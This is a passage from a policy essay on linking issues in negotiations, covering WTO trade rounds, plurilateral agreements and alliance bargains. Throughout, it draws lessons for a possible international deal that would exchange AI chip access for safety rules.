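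Carraro and Marchiori also assume that a linked agreement is worth the sum of its two parts. This is doubtful for chips and safety, because each shipment of chips adds to the danger that the safety rules are meant to reduce. If giving seven states access lowered the value of safety to each of them from 8 to 6.5, the gain from linking would fall from 3 to 1.5. The states would still vote to link, but a negotiating cost of more than 0.5 would now stop them.

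Finally, the model allows only one agreement on each subject, so states that stay out cannot form a rival group, but China could form one. In the ten-state example, a state that leaves the linked deal loses access worth 5. If China offered that state chips worth 4 without any safety conditions, the state would lose only 1 by leaving, and the members would have to relax the safety rules or offer better access to keep it.

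## Package deals in trade talks, from the Uruguay Round to the Doha deadlock

Governments have twice tried to settle the world's trade rules in one all-or-nothing package. The Uruguay Round began in 1986 and ended in 1994 with a package that also created the WTO. The Doha Round began in 2001 under almost the same rule, but its members never agreed on a package. Supporters of linking issues in negotiations usually cite the Uruguay Round, while critics usually cite Doha.

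### How the single undertaking arose

The rule was partly a reaction to the Tokyo Round (1973–1979). Governments had said that all subjects would move forward together, but they finished with ten agreements and let each country choose which to join. Officials discussed dairy products, meat and grains in separate groups, so a country could protect its farmers and still benefit from lower industrial tariffs. Some American negotiators wanted to stop the next round from ending the same way. Wolfe (2008), in *Arguing and bargaining in the WTO*, mentions that they may also have wanted other governments to face a constraint similar to their own, since they had to submit trade deals to Congress as a single package.

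In the declaration that launched the Uruguay Round, governments agreed to treat the talks as "parts of a single undertaking", though they could put early agreements into effect before the rest were ready. *Single Undertaking* (Patel, 2003), a paper for the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, describes how the phrase at first meant that governments would negotiate the subjects together, but by the end meant that every member had to accept every result.

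Wolfe reports three accounts of where the stricter rule came from. In the first, governments put the phrase into the 1986 declaration to get around Brazil and India, which wanted to keep services out of the talks. In the second, American negotiators turned to it in 1990, when they began to wonder how to close such a complex negotiation. The third dates it to 1991, when plans for a common system to settle disputes made a single legal structure look sensible. If either later date is right, developing countries negotiated for years before learning that they would have to sign everything.

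### The Uruguay bargain

Rich countries wanted stronger protection for patents and copyright, and they wanted to sell banking, telecommunications and other services abroad. Many developing countries wanted to sell more food and clothing to rich countries, which kept these goods out with tariffs, subsidies and quotas. Few governments would have accepted the other side's demands without getting something in return.

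Under the final package, every WTO member had to offer patents lasting at least 20 years, including on medicines, although poorer countries got extra time to comply. The services agreement was looser, because each government chose which services to open. Rich countries promised to cut farm tariffs by an average of 36 percent and the most distorting farm subsidies by 20 percent. They also promised to end their clothing and textile quotas over ten years.

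The package also divided interests within developing countries. According to *Cashing in on Cooperation* (Davis, 2010), Brazil's farm exporters pressed their government for a strong agreement, which helped persuade Brazilians reluctant to accept the new rules on services and patents.

Governments that disliked the package could not safely refuse it. The United States and the European Community left the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the 1947 treaty that had governed trade, when they joined the WTO. A country that stayed out of the WTO would therefore have lost its treaty right to equal treatment in the two largest markets.

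A state can sign under this kind of pressure even if the package leaves it worse off than before the talks. In the three-state example, the third state refused a package worth −1 because it would have 0 without a deal. If the other two could first take away something worth 4, refusing would leave it with −4, so it would sign. The US government could use the chip licences it now requires for exports to Singapore in much the same way.

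Many people in developing countries came to think they had made a poor bargain. Patel argues that the largest traders drove the agenda and the outcome, and imposed the results on developing countries. In compensation, the weaker countries often got promises, such as technical help with no binding commitment, or longer deadlines. The textile schedule supports part of this complaint. It let rich countries delay action on products that made up 49 percent of their imports under the old system until the last day of the ten-year schedule, while most developing countries were due to enforce patents after five years.

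Others from developing countries defended the rule. Patel quotes Julio Lacarte Muro, a Uruguayan ambassador who chaired one of the negotiating groups. He thought a package would let developing countries offset concessions in one area with gains in another. The head of the UN's trade and development agency accepted the idea but warned that one side could again end up with 90 percent of the gains. Davis points out that outsiders have since queued to join the WTO. This suggests that membership is better than exclusion, but it doesn't show that the bargain is fair.

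### Whether linkage opened farm markets

Farm trade is a hard test for linkage because farmers in rich countries are well organised and most consumers do not campaign for imports. During the Uruguay Round, Japanese farmers filled the Tokyo Dome to defend a ban on foreign rice, and French farmers ransacked a McDonald's. Japan and the European Union still made concessions they had refused in earlier talks.

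Davis (2001), in *Linkage and Legalism in Institutions*, compared 267 cases (153 Japanese and 114 European) in which the United States asked Japan or the European Union to lower a farm trade barrier between 1970 and 1999. Each case covered one product or group of products in one negotiation. She sorted the outcomes into no, minor and major liberalisation. Replacing an import quota with a tariff counted as major.

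She then scored how tightly each negotiation tied farm goods to other sectors. Talks about farm goods alone scored 0. Talks with loose links between sectors scored 1, including those of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), where each government could set its own pace. The Tokyo Round scored 2. The Uruguay Round scored 3, as did legal disputes in which one complaint covered both farm and industrial goods.

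Her statistical method, ordered probit, suits outcomes that have an order but no exact distance between them. It assumes that each case has a position on a hidden scale of liberalisation:

position = (b × linkage score) + other influences + chance

The method estimates b and two cut-off points on the scale. A case below the lower point ends with no liberalisation, one between the two points with minor liberalisation, and one above the upper point with major liberalisation. Her models also account for American threats, economic growth, government budgets and legal rulings.

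For Japan, b was 0.72, so moving from unlinked talks to the strongest linkage raised a case's position by 3 × 0.72 = 2.16 standard deviations of the chance term. That would raise a 15 percent chance of major liberalisation to about 87 percent. For the European Union, b was 0.38 and the shift was 1.14 standard deviations, enough to raise a 30 percent chance to about 73 percent.

Davis ran simulations to compare the influences, varying each one while holding the others at their average. The results are differences between two probabilities, so they are in percentage points, though she calls them percentage increases.

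| Change in the negotiation | Effect on the chance of major liberalisation, Japan | Effect, European Union |
|---|---|---|
| From no linkage to strong linkage | +70 points | +41 points |
| A legal ruling against the policy | +66 points | No clear effect |
| Early talks in a formal legal dispute | No clear effect | +24 points |
| From no American threat to the strongest | +38 points | No clear effect |
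| From 20 percent budget growth to none | About +45 points | No clear effect |

Linkage was the only one of these influences that clearly worked on both governments. The effect of American threats against Japan also depended on domestic politics. With a specific threat in place, the chance of major liberalisation was 15 percent when the governing party held 40 percent of seats in the lower house and 74 percent when it held 60 percent. Davis did not find that the effect of linkage depended on domestic politics in this way. When she published the research in 2004, she again concluded that linkage encouraged liberalisation in both places.

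The direction of the effect is more certain than its exact size. In a version of the Japanese model that leaves out legal rulings, b falls from 0.72 to 0.33, probably because many unlinked cases succeeded through rulings and that version counts them as ordinary unlinked talks. The highest linkage score also went mainly to the Uruguay Round, which supplied about 21 of the Japanese cases and 26 of the European ones. If something else made governments unusually willing to open farm markets during that round, the estimates could reflect that rather than linkage.

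One possible reason for farm reform is that governments wanted to save money. Paarlberg's *Agricultural Policy Reform and the Uruguay Round* describes large reforms in the United States and Europe in the early 1990s. In 1991–92 the Europeans agreed to cut guaranteed cereal prices by 29 percent over three years, and the US Congress had already cut farm payments in a budget law. Davis says Paarlberg treats saving money as a major motive for such reforms. Her own data show no clear link between the European Union's budget growth and its trade concessions, but she measured the Union's spending and not that of Germany or Britain, which might have wanted to save money.

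Power is another possible explanation. Reviewing Davis's book in *Agricultural Trade*, Schoppa objects that states fight over how to structure a negotiation, so the structure may reflect who is stronger. In the Tokyo Round, the Europeans kept farm trade apart from the industrial tariffs they wanted to reduce. In the Uruguay Round, the United States, backed by other farm exporters, insisted on linking them. Davis replies that structures outlast the moment when governments choose them, and that states would hardly argue over them so much if they made no difference. This reply is reasonable, but it doesn't settle how much of the 70 points is due to linkage and how much to the pressure that established it.

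The scores also measure what governments signed, which can differ from what their countries later imported. Japan eventually set a rice tariff of about 450 percent, which Schoppa calls prohibitive. A safety agreement could disappoint similarly if a government passed the promised law but set the threshold so high that it covered no models.

### Exporters against farmers

Davis attributes her result to who lobbies. If the talks cover only rice, Japanese farmers know what they could lose, while car makers have no reason to get involved. If lower tariffs on cars depend on concessions on rice, car makers have a reason to press their government to make those concessions. The link must be credible, because companies will not annoy farmers and their political allies if they expect to get the lower tariffs anyway.

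The Uruguay Round became more credible in stages. In December 1990, Latin American governments walked out of a meeting in Brussels because the United States, Europe and Japan would not agree on serious farm reform. A year later Arthur Dunkel, the head of GATT, put every subject into one draft text. Japan's export association endorsed the draft at once and urged the Japanese government to be more flexible on farm trade. Japan agreed in 1993 to import some rice.

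In the 1998 APEC talks, by comparison, members discussed many industries together, but each government could choose what to accept. Japanese companies stayed largely silent about fish, and Japan refused even a small concession, although its fishing industry had less political influence than its rice farmers. Putting many industries on the agenda was evidently not enough to get exporters to push for concessions.

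Governments can also add subjects to a negotiation to win supporters. Lee, a political scientist at the London School of Economics, writes that the United States has long done this to increase domestic support for freer trade. In an AI deal, Nvidia might play the role that exporters play in trade talks, and could lobby for testing and reporting rules in return for export licences. It would be a less reliable supporter of a halt, because companies that train frontier models are among its biggest customers.

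The comparison with farming does not fit some opponents of chip exports. Japanese farmers feared losing income, and a government could compensate them, as Japan's did with a large spending package for rural areas. Officials in Washington who oppose chip exports fear strengthening a rival. More lobbying by Nvidia would not address that fear and might make the officials more suspicious of the safety rules attached to the exports.

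### How the Doha Round stalled

Ministers launched the next round in Doha, the capital of Qatar, in November 2001. They promised to treat the "conduct, conclusion and entry into force" of the results as a single undertaking. According to Wolfe, the three terms meant that talks on all the subjects would proceed at the same time, members would agree on nothing until they had agreed on everything, and no new rule would apply to one member before it applied to all. The ministers planned to finish by January 2005.

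Their next big meeting, in Cancún in September 2003, ended without agreement. Developing countries wanted rich ones to reduce farm protection. The European Union and Japan wanted talks on investment, competition, government purchasing and customs procedures, which many poorer countries opposed. In July 2004, members dropped the first three and kept customs procedures. Even under the single undertaking, then, members could remove a subject from the agenda if they all agreed.

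In Hong Kong in 2005, ministers agreed to end farm export subsidies by 2013. These payments help farmers sell surplus food abroad below its normal price, which can ruin farmers in poorer countries. But the promise depended on agreement on the rest of the round, and ministers still could not agree on formulas for cutting tariffs and other subsidies.

The talks came closest to success in Geneva in July 2008. Pascal Lamy, the WTO's director-general, said that positions had converged on 18 of the 20 topics on his list. The talks broke down on the nineteenth, a safeguard that would let developing countries raise farm tariffs when imports surged. India wanted to be able to use it after imports rose by 10 percent, while the United States wanted a threshold of 40 percent. Because of the single undertaking, members could not adopt the results on the other 18 topics separately.

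Not all of those topics were ready to become separate agreements, though. Linking them had produced part of the progress that it later held back, because governments had often made concessions on one topic in expectation of gains on another. Some would have withdrawn their concessions if the topics had been separated.

Customs procedures and export subsidies are clearer examples of delay, because members later settled both without a full package. The Doha declaration allowed early agreements, as the 1986 declaration had, but using that exception required consensus. A government that wanted farm reform had little reason to let others get the agreements they wanted and then stop negotiating. In December 2011, ministers admitted that they were at an impasse and agreed to look for parts they could finish sooner. They concluded the customs agreement in Bali in 2013, and in Nairobi in 2015 they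 agreed to abolish farm export subsidies.

The decision on export subsidies came ten years after Hong Kong, but linkage does not explain the whole delay. By 2015 the European Union had almost stopped paying these subsidies, so giving them up had become easy. In Nairobi, ministers also recorded that they disagreed about whether to continue the Doha Round on its original terms, and they have never completed it.

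### What caused the deadlock

The single undertaking probably explains why finished work was held up for so long, but it does not explain well why members failed to agree on farm subsidies and industrial tariffs, the largest subjects. After 2011 members were free to settle these separately but still did not. If the rule had been the main obstacle, relaxing it should have led to more agreements.

In June 2008, a few weeks before the Geneva talks collapsed, Wolfe argued that the WTO needed the single-package rule. He writes that members expect gains and losses to even out across the whole system, not in each exchange. A single package also makes it harder for a government to judge everything by the one element it dislikes. The later agreements in Bali and Nairobi show that members could finish limited subjects without a full package. The failure to make bigger trades fits his view better, since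 nobody has found another way to get large farm concessions from about 160 governments.

He also disputes the idea that governments arrive knowing what they want. Even large and skilled delegations from developing countries told him that they did not really know how well they would do without a deal. Negotiators may therefore need years of argument to discover their own interests. If so, a long round is less wasteful than it looks, but it would still be a problem for a technology that changes every few months.

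The new trading powers better explain the failure on the largest subjects. In 1992 the United States and the European Community settled most of their farm dispute, and other countries largely accepted the result. The two tried something similar before Cancún with a joint paper on farm trade, but Brazil, India, China and others formed a group to oppose it. By 2008, India could stop a deal that the United States wanted. The United States could no longer threaten to move to a new organisation without India, because the WTO already guaranteed India access to the American market.

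The gains on offer were also too vague or too small to excite exporters. WTO members negotiate the maximum tariffs they may charge, and many charge much less. If a country has a maximum of 60 percent on machinery but charges 20 percent, cutting the maximum to 30 percent would prevent a future increase above that level but would not lower the tariff exporters face today. Davis wrote in 2010 that negotiators had spent so long on formulas and exceptions that exporters saw no specific gains and did not lobby for the round.

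Exporters could also get what they wanted through bilateral and regional trade agreements. By then, governments had reported 186 of these to the WTO, and Davis counted at least 100 more under negotiation. Such deals were quick and made it easier to protect sensitive industries. Foulon (2022), in *Path dependency in issue linkages and institutional choices*, uses the case of South Korea to examine why some countries refused to open farm trade further in the Doha Round while they reduced farm protection in bilateral deals. They did so partly because bilateral deals let them exclude their most sensitive products. South Korea, for example, kept rice out of its agreement with the United States.

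Separate chip deals could weaken an AI package in the same way. The United Arab Emirates got licence-free access to chips in July 2026 without making any safety commitment that other states could rely on. Its companies now have little reason to lobby for a treaty that would offer them the same chips but require inspections.

Farm politics made every other problem worse, but they alone cannot explain why the Uruguay Round succeeded and the Doha Round failed, because farmers were powerful in both. According to Davis, elections in the United States and India delayed the Doha Round because leaders feared offending important voters and their trading partners waited for the results. Wolfe mentions a related worry, that an American president near the end of his term and without special negotiating powers could not get a deal through Congress.

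These explanations overlap, and their effects cannot be separated using one unfinished round. Most plausibly, stronger developing countries could refuse an unattractive deal, exporters had little reason to save it, and under the single undertaking the resulting deadlock also blocked agreement on subjects that members could have settled.

### Why linkage worked in one round and not the other

Davis's data end in 1999 and include only one strongly linked round, which succeeded. Her definition of a negotiation includes talks that governments abandon. If she had extended the data to the Doha Round, American farm requests there would have received the highest linkage score and, in most cases, the lowest outcome score, so the estimated effect of linkage would have been smaller.

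Linking issues can also make concessions larger but a deal less likely. Suppose talks on farm goods alone have an 80 percent chance of producing a small tariff cut worth 2, and a package has a 40 percent chance of producing a large one worth 6. The package is worth more on average, 2.4 against 1.6, but it leaves the parties with nothing 60 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for separate talks. A government might reasonably take that gamble on a tariff, but it should be more reluctant when a small agreement, such as one on reporting accidents, would prevent much of the harm.

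Exporters also had better reasons to lobby in the Uruguay Round. They could see what they would gain, they had fewer other ways to get it, and after 1991 a single text tied their gains to farm reform. Davis has suggested that a near-collapse can also rally exporters, as the failure in Brussels may have done in 1990. The collapses of 2003 and 2008 did not rally them, presumably because they saw too little in the Doha package worth saving.

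A data-centre company in Singapore would face a similar choice. It might spend money lobbying for a safety law that came with licences for 20,000 chips by a fixed date. It would have much less reason to lobby for one that came with a promise that governments would later negotiate a formula for wider access, especially if it could ask Washington for its own licence in the meantime.

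## Trade agreements reached by smaller groups after Doha

Since the Doha deadlock, WTO members have negotiated new rules mainly one subject at a time, and often without the whole membership. Groups that only needed to change their own commitments have usually succeeded. Two groups that asked the WTO to adopt their agreements are still waiting, although one of them includes 131 of the 166 members.

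### Routes to a smaller agreement

Every WTO member has schedules, which list the highest tariffs it may charge and the services it has opened to foreign companies. A group of members can agree to improve their own schedules. WTO rules normally require a government to treat all its trading partners equally, so the improvements also benefit members that promised nothing. Groups first look for a critical mass of participants so that few large competitors can benefit without making commitments of their own.

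Schedules cover only tariffs and services. On other subjects, a group can ask ministers to add its agreement to Annex 4, the part of the WTO's founding treaty that lists agreements among some members. According to the treaty text in Kanth (2026), in *Trade*, ministers may do this "exclusively by consensus", so one objection can block it. All the members can also agree on one subject without waiting for the rest of a package, as they did on customs and fishing.

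| Agreement | Participants | Route | Dates | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information Technology Agreement | 82 members | Tariff schedules | Concluded 1996, critical mass 1997 | In force |
| Expansion of that agreement | More than 50 members | Tariff schedules | Concluded 2015 | In force |
| Trade Facilitation Agreement (customs) | 162 members have ratified | Whole membership | Agreed 2013, in force 2017 | In force, with some duties still to come |
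| Services domestic regulation | About 70 members | Services schedules | Agreed 2021, first effects 2024 | In force for members that changed their schedules |
| Fisheries subsidies | Open to all members | Whole membership | Agreed 2022, in force 2025 | In force, but half the subject is unfinished |
| Investment facilitation | 131 members | Annex 4 | Text finished 2023 | India objects |
| Electronic commerce | 67 members | Annex 4, with interim arrangements | Text finished 2024, arrangements announced 2026 | Some participants are ratifying it |

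### Critical mass in practice

The Information Technology Agreement abolishes tariffs on products such as computers, software, chips and chipmaking machines. Governments concluded it in December 1996, but they wanted participants to account for 90 percent of world trade in these products. They did not reach that share until more members joined in April 1997, according to the Congressional Research Service (2015). The share has since reached 97 percent, according to *Information Technology*, a page from the Office of the US Trade Representative.

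In December 2015, at the WTO's Nairobi conference, participants in the Information Technology Agreement extended it to 201 more products. Trade in these was worth about $1.3 trillion a year, nearly a tenth of world trade in goods. The WTO's *Information Technology Agreement* (2016) describes the expansion as the organisation's first major tariff-cutting deal since 1996.

A critical-mass rule stops small objectors from blocking a deal but gives large traders almost a veto. Taiwan accounted for 7 percent of the trade covered by the technology agreement. If it had stayed out of the expansion, all the other absentees together could have accounted for no more than 3 percent. China was also worried about the critical mass. Inside Trade's *Countries Reach ITA Expansion Deal After Compromise On 'Critical Mass'* (2015) reports that the other participants agreed to non-binding language about holding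 talks if the membership later became too small.

The services agreement worked in a similar way. In 2021 about 70 members agreed to make licensing for service companies clearer and quicker, and they began writing this into their WTO schedules of commitments. A country gains from a better licensing system even if its neighbours keep a bad one, so free-riding was a minor concern.

Adeyemi (2021) writes in *A 'Critical Mass' Approach to Negotiations in the WTO* that this approach needs enough participants with enough combined power in the sector. It also needs a leading country willing to press the others, for example by threatening to close its market, and free-riding must do little harm. Adeyemi concludes that the approach will not suit every subject.

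An agreement on reporting AI accidents would probably meet the condition on free-riding, but a halt on training would not. Negotiators could still have the halt take effect only once states with, for example, 90 percent of the world's advanced chips had joined, but any state with more than 10 percent could then prevent it from starting by staying out.

### Customs duties that wait for help

The Trade Facilitation Agreement commits governments to simplify their border procedures, for example by handling documents before goods arrive. All WTO members agreed to it in Bali in 2013, after taking the subject out of the Doha package. In July 2014, India tied it to another issue by refusing to let members add the agreement to the WTO's rules until they gave India more assurance about its public food stocks. Members settled that dispute in November, and the agreement took effect in February 2017,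 once two-thirds of them had ratified it.

Each developing country sorts the agreement's provisions into three categories. It applies those in Category A from the start, or a year later if it is one of the least-developed countries. It applies Category B provisions after a delay it chooses. Category C is for provisions it can carry out only with extra time and outside help.

Suppose Kenya needed help to build a single window, one place where traders submit every document that border agencies require. Kenya would put the single-window provision in Category C, say what help it needed, and arrange that help and an implementation date with donors. If it still lacked the capacity when the date came, it could get more time. This links aid to obligations within one subject, because the aid pays for the customs reform that the agreement requires. Donors have a reason to pay because their own exporters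 use the border.

Kenya can delay a reform if the help does not arrive, but donors have not promised a specific sum and face no penalty if they give too little.

Members reviewed the results of the Trade Facilitation Agreement on 4 December 2026. WTO's *Members finish review of Trade Facilitation Agreement, agree steps to boost implementation* (2026) reports that members say they have implemented 89.6 percent of their commitments, up from 71.6 percent at the end of 2021. In the least-developed countries, the share rose from 34.2 to 72.3 percent. One reform cut border crossing time from 72 hours to 30 minutes. Thirteen developing countries carried out 41 Category C measures with their own money, so some governments either needed less help than they had said or decided not to wait for it.

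These figures are good for an agreement that asks so much of poor countries, but they rely on self-reporting by governments. Single windows and cooperation between border agencies remain difficult, and some countries have trouble getting help. In October, groups of developing countries raised concerns about the future of a fund that supports the reforms because donors' contributions were uncertain, according to EconoTimes' *WTO Members Renew Year-End Goal for Trade Facilitation Review* (2026).

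An AI agreement could copy much of this. Kenya might accept a duty to inspect large data centres but put it in Category C until donors had trained the inspectors. A slow customs office mostly delays traders, but someone could use a data centre full of advanced chips to train a dangerous model before the first inspector arrived. Suppliers could prevent this by sending the chips only once the inspectors were ready.

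### Half an agreement on fishing

In 2022, WTO members agreed to ban subsidies for illegal fishing, for unregulated fishing on the high seas, and for fishing depleted stocks without trying to restore them. They postponed the harder issue of subsidies that help fleets grow too large and catch too much. The bans took effect in September 2025.

Members kept the two parts partly linked. The first part will end four years after it took effect if members have not agreed on comprehensive rules by then, unless the WTO's General Council, which includes all members, decides otherwise. The deadline is meant to stop governments from keeping the easy part and neglecting the rest, but it could also end the rules already in force.

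Ministers meeting in Yaoundé, Cameroon, promised in March 2026 to finish the negotiations on fishing subsidies. That promise was uncertain until they agreed to circulate a statement of Indonesia's concerns about the law of the sea, according to the International Institute for Sustainable Development's *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes*. Full negotiations should restart in 2027, and subsidies for fleets that fish far from home could be a major issue, according to Trade β Blog's *Chair calls for WTO fish subsidy talks to be more concrete* (2026).

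Poorer states could ask for a similar deadline in an AI agreement, so that accident reporting would end after four years unless developer states had provided the compute they promised. That would give poorer states some leverage, but if the compute never came, every state would lose the reports, including the poorer ones.

### India against 131 members

In December 2017, 70 WTO members began work on an agreement to make foreign investment easier. They finished the text in November 2023. The agreement requires governments to publish their investment rules, simplify applications and cooperate with one another. Jose points out in *The World Trade Organization Investment Facilitation Agreement in the Run-Up* that it does not open markets, protect investments or let investors sue governments. As in the customs agreement, poorer countries can tie some duties to the help they receive. Jose considers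 this a key reason many of them were willing to sign.

Participants would extend the benefits to investors from every WTO member. They could not put the whole agreement into their schedules because schedules do not cover investment in mines or factories. They asked to add it to Annex 4 instead, first at a conference in Abu Dhabi in February 2024. By October 2026 they had tried twelve times without success, according to Trade β Blog's *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up* (2026).

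India, South Africa and Türkiye were the main objectors. South Africa withdrew its objection in December 2025, and Türkiye did the same at the opening of the Yaoundé conference. On 28 March, Cameroon, the host country, and Mozambique, speaking for the African Group, reportedly pleaded with India not to block an agreement that might bring more investment to Africa, but India still blocked it. Geneva Watch (2026), a trade newsletter, reports that all 165 other members supported adding the agreement to the WTO's rules.

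The agreement had 129 participants at the time and now has 131. Of these, 94 are developing economies, including 29 least-developed countries. Most rich countries also take part, as does China, which Kanth describes as the leader of the initiative.

India's trade minister, Piyush Goyal, said that adding the agreement risked "eroding the functional limits of the WTO", and that members should first agree on safeguards for all agreements among smaller groups. India also argues that the group never had permission to negotiate, because WTO members dropped investment from the Doha Round in 2004 and India reads that decision as a mandate not to negotiate on it.

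This argument has some force, because a government that worked to remove a subject from a package has reason to object if others bring it back through a smaller group. Opponents also fear that such groups will divert attention from farm trade and leave small delegations with too many talks to follow. Supporters reply that earlier groups also negotiated without a mandate from everyone. It is also hard for India to present its veto as a defence of developing countries when 94 of them have joined.

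Lowy Institute's *What is India's game at the WTO?* (2026) suggests that India may also be seeking leverage in other disputes, much as it used the customs agreement in 2014. In St. Martin News Network's *Impasse at the WTO on investment facilitation*, Sauvant and Aggarwal put more weight on principle as a motive, because India has already made many of the same reforms at home. They expect the veto to hurt India's reputation with investors. The veto does little direct harm to India, though, since India was not going to change its rules and Indian investors can still benefit from reforms that other countries make on their own.

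On 16 September 2026, India circulated principles for developing safeguards on agreements among smaller groups, leaving the safeguards themselves for later talks. A few days earlier, a BRICS summit in New Delhi had called for "appropriate pathways" for such agreements. Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026) reports that experts disagree about whether India has softened its position or only wants to look more conciliatory.

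Sauvant and Aggarwal suggest safeguards that members could adopt quickly in a declaration accompanying the agreement. The declaration would confirm that the agreement sets no precedent, stays open to everyone and does not affect the rights of countries outside it. But India circulated its paper within wider talks on reforming the WTO, which also cover voting, subsidies and the treatment of developing countries. If India insists on settling all of these together, a modest agreement on investment paperwork will again be part of a package.

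Some of the investment agreement's participants may make this harder. Forty of them belong to the African, Caribbean and Pacific group of countries, which said in October that agreements among smaller groups must stay within the WTO's mandate. This is also one of India's arguments.

### The electronic commerce agreement

After objectors kept its agreement out of Annex 4, the electronic commerce group announced interim arrangements in Yaoundé. Its members would bring the agreement into force among themselves while still seeking to have it added to the WTO's rules. The WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, agreed to act as depositary, the official who receives each country's ratification. The group also wanted support from the WTO's staff, including help with settling disputes.

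These plans started a new argument. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that Pakistan objected to the use of WTO institutions without the other members' consent, though not to the agreement's content. India asked on what basis the arrangements were operating. The United States and Brazil, which normally accept agreements among smaller groups, also raised doubts. Singapore and China, both members of the group, defended the arrangements.

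Okonjo-Iweala replied that her role complied with international law and that no WTO rule prevented it. In October, the US government said she had no authority to act as depositary, while the European Union said she did, according to Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026).

None of this has stopped the participants from going ahead. The objectors can contest who keeps the records and whose staff help with disputes, but they cannot prevent 67 governments from making promises to one another. Switzerland opened a public consultation on the agreement on 14 October, which will run until 28 January 2027 (Ziegler 2026, *WTO*).

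### Two moratoriums at Yaoundé

In 1998, WTO members promised not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions, according to IISD's *A Turning Point for Digital Trade Policy* (2026). The promise probably covers downloaded books and software, though members have never settled exactly what it means. They repeatedly renewed this moratorium, which was due to expire at the end of March 2026.

A second moratorium concerned patents and copyright. It prevented governments from bringing complaints that another government had deprived them of an expected benefit without breaking any WTO rule. Many developing countries valued this protection.

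In Yaoundé, the US government wanted to make the moratorium on duties permanent, while several developing countries wanted to keep the option of charging them. Some developing countries then linked the two moratoriums, so that they would get longer protection from complaints if they had to accept a longer ban on duties. In principle, this could have worked like the two-state bargain over safety rules and chips, with each side giving way on the subject it cared about less.

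The US government reduced its demand to an extension until the end of 2030, but this failed because two members still disliked the result. USTR's *Press Release Regarding the WTO’s 14th Ministerial Conference* (2026) states that 164 members agreed to the extension and that Brazil and Türkiye blocked it. Both moratoriums lapsed. Members also failed to adopt a plan for talks on WTO reform, although the same press release says that every member endorsed it. The Centre for European Reform, a think tank, attributes this to the United States' refusal to approve the plan without the extension.

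In a later article also headed *Trade* (Kanth, 2026), anonymous delegates blamed the US government for linking everything to the moratorium on duties. But the developing countries had added a link of their own, and Brazil and Türkiye cast the vetoes. The extension was almost the only substantive decision before the ministers, according to Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026). A short agenda does little to prevent deadlock if governments can hold back the easy items until they get their way on the hard one.

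Geneva Watch's *MC14 Decisions Postponed to July GC Meeting* (2026) reports that Türkiye dropped its opposition to a temporary extension in May, but Brazil did not. The US government still linked the two moratoriums, and USTR said in a statement that month that without the one on duties there would be no moratorium on complaints and no WTO work programme on electronic commerce. Developing countries wanted the programme, so the US government was using it to put more pressure on Brazil. Brazil held out, and the moratorium on duties remained lapsed after the General Council met in October, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*.

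The damage has been smaller than it first appeared. Members resumed the reform talks in Geneva without the ministers' formal approval. Most had already agreed in other trade deals not to charge digital duties, as *The TRIPS NVC Moratorium Lapsed. That's the Real Story* points out, so losing the protection from complaints may matter more. In May, the United States and some other members made their own duty-free agreement and invited the rest to join. John Denton, head of the International Chamber of Commerce, welcomed it but warned that "no one should pretend this is a substitute" for an agreement among all members, The Nation Thailand reports.

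### What an AI group would have to build for itself

Governments can make an AI safety agreement without the approval of a body that decides by consensus, such as the WTO. If the United States, China and the main chip-making countries signed their own treaty, India and Brazil could not veto it. Outsiders would gain a veto only if the group asked such a body to adopt the treaty. They could then demand chips or money in return for their consent, even if the treaty placed no obligations on them.

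The group would have to provide for itself what the electronic commerce participants hoped to get from the WTO. One of the governments could easily serve as depositary, but the group would also need staff, a committee where members could question one another, and a way to settle disputes. If the US government accused China of hiding a training run, for example, someone both governments trusted would have to examine the evidence. A new body could take years to earn that trust, and poorer countries might see it as a club of chip suppliers.

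Some larger bodies could recognize a safety treaty even if one member objected. The United Nations General Assembly, for example, can vote to welcome a treaty or ask UN staff to assist with it. Its resolutions generally do not bind states, but the treaty would already bind those that had ratified it.

Supplying licence-free chips only to members of an AI agreement would also conflict with the WTO's rule of equal treatment, which covers exports as well as imports. Suppliers could not avoid the conflict through their schedules, because improvements made there benefit all WTO members. Adding the agreement to Annex 4 would require consensus, and countries excluded from the chips would have good reason to object. Suppliers would probably rely on the WTO's national security exception, as the US government does for its existing chip controls. That defence is easier to make for a rule about guarding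 data centres than for one that rewards countries for unrelated purchases, such as soybeans.

An AI group could still hope to join a larger body later. The electronic commerce participants worked out their interim arrangements only after others had blocked them. AI negotiators could include interim arrangements in the first draft, with a depositary, a budget and a dispute procedure, so that the safety rules would take effect even if no larger organisation adopted them.

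## Earlier bargains that exchanged technology or money for restraint

In trade rounds, governments mostly exchange one kind of market access for another, and a tariff cut can't be used as a weapon. In a deal on chips and safety rules, some states would provide technology while others accepted limits on something dangerous. Governments have struck bargains of this sort over nuclear weapons and chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The United States refused to join a similar bargain over deep-seabed mining, and governments are still negotiating one over pandemics.

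### Trade offers in alliance talks

The most direct statistical evidence on whether a side offer helps close a security deal comes from military alliances. In *Does Issue Linkage Work?*, Poast (2012) studied European alliance negotiations between 1860 and 1945, in which governments sometimes offered better terms of trade along with military support. He included failed talks, which most research on linkage leaves out, and used matching to compare negotiations that included a trade offer with similar ones that did not.

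A trade offer raised the chance of agreement by 36 percentage points. For example, if 40% of talks succeeded without an offer, 76% of similar talks would have succeeded with one.

Because Poast counted failed talks, his estimate avoids one weakness of Davis's farm-trade data, which end before the Doha Round collapsed. But matching can adjust only for differences that the researcher has recorded. Governments may have offered trade when they could already tell that the other side wanted the alliance and would have agreed anyway, which would make the estimate too high. Most alliance talks also involved only a few governments, so they are better evidence for a deal between the United States and China than for one that 166 states could veto.

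Poast also asked whether governments kept these linked promises. *Can Issue Linkage Improve Treaty Credibility?* (Poast, 2013) examines buffer states, which lie between two rivals that are at war or recently were. Allies have good reason to abandon them because invasion is so likely. Buffer states whose alliances included trade provisions suffered fewer invasions and occupations than those whose alliances did not. The trade may have given allies something to protect, or allies may have signed trade deals mainly with states they already meant to defend.

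### Nuclear technology

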